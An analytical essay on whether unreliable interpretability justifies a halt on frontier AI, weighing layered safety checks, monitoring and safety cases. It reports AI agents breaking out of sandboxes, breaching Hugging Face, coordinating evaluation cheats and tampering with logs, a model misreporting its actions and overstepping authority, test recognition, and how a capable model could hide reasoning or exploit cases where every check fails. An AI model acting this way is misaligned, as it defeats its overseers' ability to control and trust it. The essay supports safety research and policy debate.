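The newest example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

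Better test recognition could therefore explain some of that improvement, but probably not all of it, since Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and scored almost as well, at 3.3 per cent. The scores alone don't show how much test recognition contributed. Repeating the scenarios with the model's awareness of testing suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would give some idea.

### Whether the findings changed any decision

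Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after finding that both models recognised tests. After the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, it recommended more realistic evaluations and proposed making internal audits a standard part of pre-release checks. The contents list of the Opus 4.5 system card includes another experiment on suppressing awareness of testing, so Anthropic at least continued the practice. The findings changed how the company tested its models, but none of these accounts describes a reading of a model's internals that stopped a release.

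Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

Both ratings refer to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, on four grounds: the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training the current models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. Internal inspection fits most naturally under the alignment assessment, so even a much better tool would directly strengthen only one of the four. The report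 also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

How much weight each kind of evidence gets is a matter of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains about Anthropic's risk ratings in general, saying that "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. If a company doesn't say in advance what internal finding would make it withhold a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the inspection could have changed the decision.

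In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from that month to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic*. The company wants to use the time to protect its models' weights better and raise its alignment standards. Amodei called the decision precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. He may extend the delay if progress by January doesn't satisfy him. This is one company's temporary pause, well short of an enforced halt, and he didn't attribute it to anything researchers saw inside a model.

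### Incidents outside the test

The most serious public incident of 2026 happened in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then investigated. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's account, republished by beSpacific (2026).

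About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board. In four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part. In a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted that agent's written reasoning, which described another agent's apparent activity as malicious.

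The investigators learned all of this from the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to one another. None of it required reading activations, so the incident is poor evidence for or against the reliability of interpretability tools. It does show that investigators can learn a great deal from transcripts when agents plan in plain language.

Activations might have helped most with the question of motive. METR judged that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Agents that shared a message board could influence one another's stated reasons, and activations might have provided a partly independent check. The same LessWrong discussion includes a complaint that OpenAI set extremely restrictive terms for access. Investigators can use their tools only on the material that a company lets them examine.

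OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have been based on the model's behaviour. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), describes internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which a developer measures by watching what a model does. If the report is right, an ordinary behavioural test has already stopped a frontier release, whereas the inspections of Claude models have so far led to further testing.

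Anthropic's later incidents came to light in a similar way. The company's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes four kinds of action it had observed. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

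### The record against Amodei's 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By November 2026, little time remained, whether the deadline was the start or the end of 2027.

The company had made progress towards part of it. The sentence-writing autoencoder and the Jacobian lens did not exist when he wrote. Researchers have since used them on frontier models to detect when a model is aware of tests or graders without saying so, and to trace a fault to the training data that caused it. Use of the Jacobian lens is also no longer limited to one laboratory, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a freely available model.

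Reliable inspection is much further off. The autoencoder produces a substantial rate of false claims about the text a model is reading, and that rate did not fall as its training continued. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. That helps someone looking for ideas to test, but it is a poor basis for a verdict that a company can't check by other means.

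Nobody can say whether the tools detect "most" problems either, because that would require a list of the problems a model actually has, and the closest substitute is the record of what models have gone on to do. The break-in at Hugging Face and the four kinds of action that Anthropic described in October became known through what the models did. Inspections have mainly helped to explain behaviour or to show which test results deserved less trust. To judge the goal fairly, a company would have to record the problems it predicted from internal inspection before releasing a model, then compare them with the problems that appeared afterwards.

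## The reply that several imperfect checks can add up to assurance

No company relies on internal inspection alone to decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Most researchers who doubted the reliability of inspection in 2025 favoured layered assurance, or defence in depth, which combines several imperfect checks. Whether this answers the argument for a halt depends on how good each check is, but more on whether the checks fail on the same models.

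### How weak checks combine

To illustrate, if a developer had three checks that each missed 20 per cent of misaligned models, and the checks failed independently, all three would miss the same model in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. Nanda's suggested standard of 99.9 per cent allows a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Four independent checks would miss 0.16 per cent of misaligned models, which falls short of that standard, but five would miss about 0.03 per cent, which meets it.

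Suppose that one misaligned model in ten has some property that defeats all three checks at once, while each check still independently misses 20 per cent of the others. The total miss rate is then 10 per cent plus nine tenths of 0.8 per cent, or about 10.7 per cent. More checks with the same weakness would barely help, because the total could never fall below 10 per cent.

| How the checks fail (invented figures) | Each check misses | Three checks all miss | Five checks all miss |
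|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| One model in ten defeats every check, and each check misses 20% of the rest | 28% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| One model in ten defeats every check, and each check misses 11% of the rest | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

A developer who measured each check separately could find that each had a miss rate of 20 per cent, whether the checks were independent or shared a serious blind spot. But the combined miss rate would be more than 12 times higher with the blind spot. To find out whether the checks share one, the developer has to run them all on the same models and count how often they fail together.

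The best case for interpretability rests on the same arithmetic. Suppose the models that defeat all three checks recognise tests and behave well in them. A fourth behavioural test, as good as the first three but with the same weakness, would lower the total miss rate from 10.7 to 10.1 per cent. A probe that caught only 30 per cent of misaligned models, whether or not they recognised tests, would lower it to 7.5 per cent. The weaker check helps more because it fails on different models. The example is fairly realistic, since Anthropic's inspections found models that recognised tests without saying so.

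There is little direct evidence on how independent the real checks are. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, both the people reading transcripts and the probes for deception raised false alarms over the models' harmless habits, so their errors partly overlapped. Training the models on correct answers gave the auditors different information and exposed a sandbagging model they had previously judged safe to deploy.

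### Jobs for an unreliable tool

In his May 2025 post, Nanda proposed several uses for interpretability that don't require it to be reliable. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time, so they could serve as a first filter that triggers a more compute-intensive check, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought. Interpretability could also improve behavioural tests, by changing whether a model classifies its situation as a test or by revealing that it passed only because it had done so. Researchers could use it to investigate odd behaviour too, such as a model that seems to put security flaws in important code. Even an unreliable tool can suggest an explanation they would not have thought of, which they can then test by other means.

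The 0.8 per cent figure above assumes that an alarm from any one check is enough to stop a model. That assumption fails when a probe is used as a first filter. Each later check then examines only what the previous one flagged, so a dangerous case has to set off every check to be caught. Three checks that each catch 80 per cent would together catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, and miss about 49 per cent.

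The chain has the advantage of few false alarms. If each of three checks independently flags 10 per cent of harmless cases, all three will flag only 0.1 per cent of them. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, 27 per cent of harmless cases will raise one, or 41 per cent with five checks. A developer therefore has to choose between missing few dangerous cases and raising few false alarms, or make the first check so sensitive that it misses almost no dangerous cases.

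A filter monitoring a deployed model may have many chances to catch the same misconduct. If it detects one suspicious action in ten and an agent needs 50 such actions to reach its goal, the chance that it misses them all is about 0.5 per cent, again assuming independence. This supports using monitoring against long, clumsy campaigns, but not against harm that takes a single step.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

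Before releasing a model that has passed an audit, developers want to know how likely it is to be misaligned. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and an audit wrongly flags 10 per cent of the aligned ones.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned and an audit wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones. If the audit detects 80 per cent of the misaligned models, 10 of them pass, along with 855 good models. A clean result then lowers the probability that a model is misaligned from 5 per cent to 10/865, or about 1.2 per cent. If the audit detects only 30 per cent, 35 misaligned models pass and the probability falls only to about 3.9 per cent, so a clean result provides very little assurance.

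The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who thinks that half of all such models are misaligned would put the probability of misalignment at about 18 per cent after a clean result from the better audit, and at 44 per cent after a clean result from the worse one. Two people who agree on everything about an audit can therefore disagree about whether its result justifies a release.

No company has a well-supported detection rate to put into this calculation. In one of Anthropic's rehearsals, an auditor caught all three saboteurs. That result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, which would lower a 5 per cent risk only to 3.6 per cent. The auditor would need 14 successes in a row to support a rate of 80 per cent, and about 3,000 to support 99.9 per cent. An Anthropic audit has also missed a saboteur, and all of these cases involved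 planted flaws.

A low detection rate matters less while models can do only limited damage, as the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's assessment suggested. But the models' limited ability to do damage gives little reason to trust the audit itself.

### Behavioural tests, sandboxes and monitors

Interpretability would add to several other kinds of check, which have their own weaknesses. Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused to help. AISI's summary, *Investigating models for misalignment*, describes such evaluations as "still nascent". They have to establish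 what a model will do, which is harder than showing what it can do.

Behavioural tests have nevertheless stopped a release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. OpenAI found this ordinary, visible deception without needing to read the model's goals.

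Sandboxes are a different kind of protection because they work whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. It acknowledges that the Hugging Face break-in showed the danger of relying on sandboxes alone.

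OpenAI's monitoring now uses interpretability much as Nanda proposed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

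According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use after the probes run, and investigating agents can read the full transcript. If these later stages look only at the cases the probes flag, the system's detection rate can't exceed that of the probes. The two later stages also read much of the same text, so reasoning that leaves out the real plan could mislead both.

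OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, the replay is better evidence that the system would catch a similar incident than that it would catch a new kind.

A real incident in September is more informative. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One layer failed and another caught the failure, which is how layered assurance is supposed to work. But the attempt left obvious traces, and Business Today credits the monitoring system as a whole, so we can learn little from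 the case about how much the probes contributed.

### Reading the written reasoning

The chain of thought has probably been the most useful of these layers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A model's monitorability is how well people or other models can identify properties of its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI has measured it by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

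Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) promoted this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but they wrote that it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed, like every other known way of overseeing AI. They recommended using it alongside existing safety methods. Because it might be fragile, they also advised developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

A model could defeat this layer by keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI studied whether models can do this, using a test called CoT-Control that gives them instructions about their reasoning, separately from the answer. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a later investigation, a model might have to leave out a particular word, number every sentence, or reason in Spanish while answering an exam question. The models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent on CoT-Control.

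These low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning on request would probably struggle to keep out a whole plan. But following an arbitrary instruction is a different task from hiding something. A model could score badly when told to reason in Spanish and still have learned in training to omit whatever was penalized, without deciding to. A model also doesn't need to control its written reasoning if it can do the dangerous part without writing it down.

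The trend is discouraging. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) then investigated what drives such changes, using two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control its reasoning when asked.

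They found that models can do more without writing out their reasoning if they are better at predicting text or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can improve control over the reasoning, as can training on text generated by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had given similar reasons in September in his essay *An Alien Mind*. According to RBC-Ukraine's news report on the essay, *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, another of his reasons is that models increasingly interact with other AI systems.

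This decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes that developers deliberately train for readable reasoning, as they do for good behaviour. The paper's method restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it or penalised what a monitor flagged. In undamaged models, the method improved how well both chain-of-thought monitors and activation probes predicted safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

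That result weakens the claim that developers can't prevent the loss of this layer. However, restoring reasoning that researchers have degraded in a known way is easier than keeping reasoning faithful in a model that has an incentive to conceal it. Restoration also requires training that affects the reasoning, which developers usually avoid for fear of teaching concealment. Both kinds of monitor improved together, which helps detection but also suggests that they can depend on the same information, and that would make them less independent as checks.

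### What a safety case would need from interpretability

Turning a collection of checks into assurance requires an argument that together they are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should be clear enough to check and ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

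OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

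How much a safety case relies on interpretability depends on its central argument. *Safety Cases*, an online guide, describes one kind that depends on understanding the final model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. This kind would rely almost entirely on interpretability, which is nowhere near able to support it. Another kind is based on the claim that the training process led the model to pursue the intended goal. A third is based on the claim that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were misaligned, and it relies on monitoring and on exercises in which a team tries to defeat the safeguards.

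OpenAI's guidelines draw mainly on arguments about training and safeguards. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should remove opportunities to cheat from training tasks, keep records that agents can't alter, and set up live monitoring that can catch most misconduct and automatically pause a run. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't reward the model for making that reasoning look innocent.

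The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress. Interpretability is obviously useful here, because models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. But a threshold needs a measure that developers can trust to within a stated margin of error. Anthropic's present measures allow rough comparisons between tests but don't meet that standard.

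For monitoring, a safety case could use a probe that nobody fully understands, as long as its developers had measured how often it misses real attempts. They would also have to show that it catches some attempts the other monitors miss, and repeat the measurements for each new model. This requires much less than reading a model's goals, but nobody has published this much evidence for deception that arose in ordinary training.

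Outside assessors have begun testing parts of OpenAI's argument. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining these claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion.
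- Models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims are not independent. If the last one is false, the absence of detected subversion during internal use is much weaker evidence, and some of the clean test results become doubtful too. A safety case can therefore appear to rest on four separate claims when two of them depend on another.

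Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's researchers monitor and debug training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed, which would give some direct evidence about the blind spots those checks share. But thezvi complains that this falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

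thezvi wrote that carrying out all of the September guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model strategically gave up. Otherwise, a company could record few incidents because its sandboxes worked, and overlook what its models had been trying to do.

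### When a capable model looks for the gaps

Supporters of a halt have a strong objection to multiplying the miss rates. The calculation treats the checks' failures as accidents, but a model trying to evade the checks could look for a case in which they all fail. If one situation in 125 gets past all three checks, the combined miss rate is still 0.8 per cent, but a model that could recognise such situations would only have to wait for one. Anthropic's missed saboteur is a small-scale example, although people had chosen when it would misbehave.

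In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the abilities that let an AI notice and exploit advantages across many fields would also let it notice chances to subvert its operators. They add that today's models probably have fairly basic and shallow thoughts compared with a superintelligence, so reading an AI's thoughts will get harder. On this view, greater capability can cause every layer of checks to fail together, because the same model could recognise a test, leave its plan out of its written reasoning, find a flaw in the sandbox and mislead a weaker model assigned to watch it.

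They also doubt that people would respond properly to a warning. They imagine that researchers get extremely lucky and build alarms that catch a fraction of deceptive thoughts, then ask, "When the alarm goes off, will everyone just stop?" They fear that engineers will instead train the model until it stops setting off the alarm. False alarms would make this more tempting. In the example of 1,000 models, even the better audit flags 95 good models and only 40 bad ones, so a company facing an alarm could correctly say that the model was probably fine.

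Companies' behaviour in 2026 partly answers that question. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. That is closer to discarding a bad candidate and trying again than to training a model until it no longer sets off the alarm, so it puts much less pressure on models to hide what the alarm is meant to detect. OpenAI also bars graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, to keep that reasoning usable as an alarm. But its November research suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model's control over its reasoning anyway, so such precautions may slow the loss of that alarm without preventing it.

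The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they are describing superintelligence, while developers also have to manage the systems they have now. Those systems often fail clumsily. The agents that broke into Hugging Face discussed their plans in plain language, and GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests designed to detect this. Against such models, several imperfect checks can greatly reduce the chance of serious harm, and interpretability is worth including even if it detects only a modest share of problems. Some AI control researchers, who design safeguards for models that may be misaligned, also rely mainly on what a model can't do and assume that its reasoning won't be readable. Their arguments can hold without a readable chain of thought, but not once a model can do those things.

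This reply works only up to some level of capability, and nobody knows where that level is. Pachocki, whose company has built one of the most elaborate sets of checks, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports. When a set of checks gives good assurance for one model, the developer therefore still has to show that it does so for the next, and be willing to stop if it doesn't.

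## Whether unreliable interpretability supports a halt or something less

A developer can promise to stop if its checks prove unreliable for the next model, whereas supporters of a halt want governments to stop every developer before anyone trains that model. Both positions start from the premise that interpretability is unreliable, so they must differ in their other premises.

Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article by the scholar Tamlyn Hunt, moves from one to the other very quickly. Hunt cites Yampolskiy's work to argue that nobody can understand or predict even today's AI, so nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. Any safeguards will be "only probabilistic, not airtight", and the world should therefore stop developing frontier models now. The argument works only with three further premises:

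- Developers have to show that a model is safe. Critics don't have to show that it is dangerous.
- Nothing except a reliable reading of the model's goals could show that it is safe.
- Nobody can tell in advance which frontier model will be the first dangerous one.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the evidence puts the chance that the next frontier model causes a catastrophe between one in a million and one in a hundred, and everyone agrees that one in 10,000 would be tolerable. The company may go ahead if critics have to prove danger, because the true figure could be one in a million, but it must stop if it has to prove safety, because the figure could be one in a hundred. Better interpretability would narrow the range, but it can't determine which end of the range should count.

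Existing rules provide precedents for both sides. Aircraft and medicines need approval before they reach the public, but most software does not. Amodei cites mortgage lending as a case where opacity already prevents the use of AI, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Opponents of a moratorium reply that governments don't pause most new technologies, and that anyone who wants an exception should justify it. The usual justification is that the harm would be enormous and irreversible, but that is what the two sides dispute. How much of the burden of proof someone places on developers therefore depends partly on how plausible they already find the catastrophe.

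Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make a case for a halt that doesn't depend on who bears the burden of proof. The four work at MIRI and wrote the draft treaty that would put MIRI's proposed halt into effect. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and that governments already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. Anyone who accepts the 10 per cent figure has grounds to object to further development without a rule about the burden of proof. But the figure summarises opinions, and it covers all future AI rather than the next model. The draft also explicitly puts the burden on developers, by requiring governments to assume that any unauthorised development beyond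 its training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

Deciding whether to halt also requires deciding how much proof of safety is enough. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Hunt rejects this, arguing that a superintelligence would exploit even the smallest gap. Yampolskiy, who agrees that safeguards can only be probabilistic, told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 to 2 per cent, and that this might be better than nothing.

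A safety method with a 2 per cent chance of working is better than nothing if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway. If governments can prevent that, the 98 per cent chance of failure is a reason to do so. Hunt and Yampolskiy may therefore disagree more about whether stopping is feasible than about how safe the technology is. Hunt's demand for airtight safeguards is too strong to be useful, because no aircraft or power station would meet it.

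### What other evidence could meet the burden

MIRI holds that behaviour in a test can't show how a superintelligence would act when it had a real chance to take over. It says a theory of intelligence might in principle predict this from a system's training, but people could test the theory properly only once, on a system with the power to kill them if the theory was wrong. Interpretability has the same problem, because nobody could confirm that a tool detects a superintelligence's plans without a superintelligence to try it on.

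Developers can argue that a current model is safe by pointing to what it cannot do, such as escape a well-built sandbox. This argument doesn't require reading the model's internals, so the second premise is much weaker for current models than for superintelligence.

However, companies have not always kept such protections in place. Gioino (October 2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, had warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies. Alan Chan, one of the GovAI researchers, thought companies' published evaluations may not reflect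 how they use their models.

This is good evidence against how companies have applied their checks. It supports requiring them to turn the checks on during internal use, which is a much smaller step than a halt. It also shows that putting the burden of proof on developers achieves little if they produce nearly all the evidence and nobody else can examine it.

### People can't be read either

A common objection to the whole argument is that societies trust judges, generals and banks' chief accountants with a great deal even though nobody can read their goals, so unreadable goals alone can't be enough to disqualify someone from a position of trust.

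Supporters of a halt can answer that people have thousands of years of experience with other people, who have similar needs and roughly similar abilities. Copies of an AI model also fail together in a way that people don't. Suppose a government employs 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. About ten will be disloyal, and the rest can catch them. If the government instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, and that model has a 1 per cent chance of having a disloyal goal, the average number of disloyal workers is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are disloyal and nobody is left to catch them.

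AI models are in some ways easier to study than people. A company can run the same model through thousands of situations, record every activation and change any weight, none of which anyone can do to an accountant. Some opponents of a pause argue that this makes AI far easier to align than people, because training adjusts the whole network directly and would tend to remove a secret plan that contributed nothing to the score. That is a reasonable hope for such plans, but it is less reassuring about a goal that leads a model to behave well whenever it suspects a test, because training would then reward the behaviour that goal produces.

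The comparison best supports limiting an AI's power. Societies appoint officials whose minds they can't read, but they give them narrow authority, auditors and fixed terms, and they avoid giving anyone so much power that nobody could remove them. Developers could treat present models the same way. Superintelligence would be different because, according to MIRI, no such limits would hold.

### The gap between the next model and superintelligence

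Nanda's 2025 forecast was about superintelligence and did not cover the systems that will come before it. Supporters who use it to argue for halting frontier work now also need the third premise, that nobody will recognize the first dangerous model until it is too late.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit AI training by how capable the finished model will be, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They therefore propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and their draft prohibits new models that need more than 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the limit would rule out new models on the scale of some already in use.

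They don't claim that those models were dangerous. They chose the limit because it lies below the level at which they expect danger, and because better training methods will make models of any given size more capable. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, which could take the world from ordinary models to superintelligence in months or a few years. If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to police everyone who ran a copy as well as everyone who trained a new one, which would require much more intrusive controls.

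Unreliable interpretability is a stronger reason to stop now if a dangerous model is likely to come soon. Suppose someone believes that the first dangerous model will appear in one of the next ten generations, with each equally likely. The next generation then has a 10 per cent chance of producing it. If five generations pass safely, the chance for the sixth is 20 per cent, so on this view each safe generation raises the risk of the next. Someone who instead gives equal odds to each of the next hundred generations would put the risk of the next one at only 1 per cent. Neither person can tell which model will be dangerous, but the first has a much stronger reason to stop.

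Interpretability has little to do with this premise, because even a perfect tool could not read the goals of a model that hasn't been trained. It could, however, examine unfinished versions during training, which would allow a developer to proceed in small steps and stop at the first bad sign. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for medium-sized models. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they found worrying abilities or behaviour. The proposal doesn't extend to larger models, whose behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide. If tools could reliably detect whether a model was behaving differently because inspectors were watching, the case for stopping larger training runs outright would be weaker.

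The events of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests and shelved the model before the public could use it. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. If a model is capable enough, testing it may itself be dangerous, and stopping once the tests reveal a problem would be too late.

### Different conclusions from the same shortfall

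MIRI's draft agreement is the most demanding response. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it with the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce limits on training, track AI chips, and prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

A broader group has made a less specific request. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, as quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)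 also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike the 2023 letter, which requested a temporary pause. But the ban it calls for is on superintelligence, not frontier models. Someone could sign it and still want companies to train the next model if they believed that model would fall well short of superintelligence. A signatory who thinks nobody can tell where superintelligence begins has much more reason to support MIRI's limits.

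Requiring proof of safety seems popular. A poll quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) found that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5 per cent supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The poll does not show what respondents would accept as proof.

Amodei's 2025 programme aimed to make interpretability reliable before AI became too powerful. He wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability before a release, so that they could learn from one another. He didn't want governments to make companies scan their models' internals, because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require. The export controls he favoured were meant to allow another year or two to develop better tools. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United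 States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if Amodei's figures are right, the plan helps only if the leading companies use their lead to wait for those tools.

In September 2026 he went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. None of these steps requires anyone to read a model's goals, although the evaluators could use interpretability. Goodfire, one of the groups OpenAI has since let in, specialises in it.

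| Response | What would stop | Role of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | New training above a fixed size, and research that advances general-purpose AI | Its weakness is one reason for the halt |
| Statement from the Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | None stated |
| Amodei in 2025 | Nothing, though the leaders might delay | The main thing to buy time for |
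| Amodei in September 2026 | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | A possible tool for outside evaluators |
| Continued development with layered checks | A model or training run that fails a check | One check among several |

Supporters of the different responses disagree mainly about how near superintelligence is, whether governments can cooperate, and how much risk to accept in the meantime. Interpretability results alone are not enough to choose between the responses.

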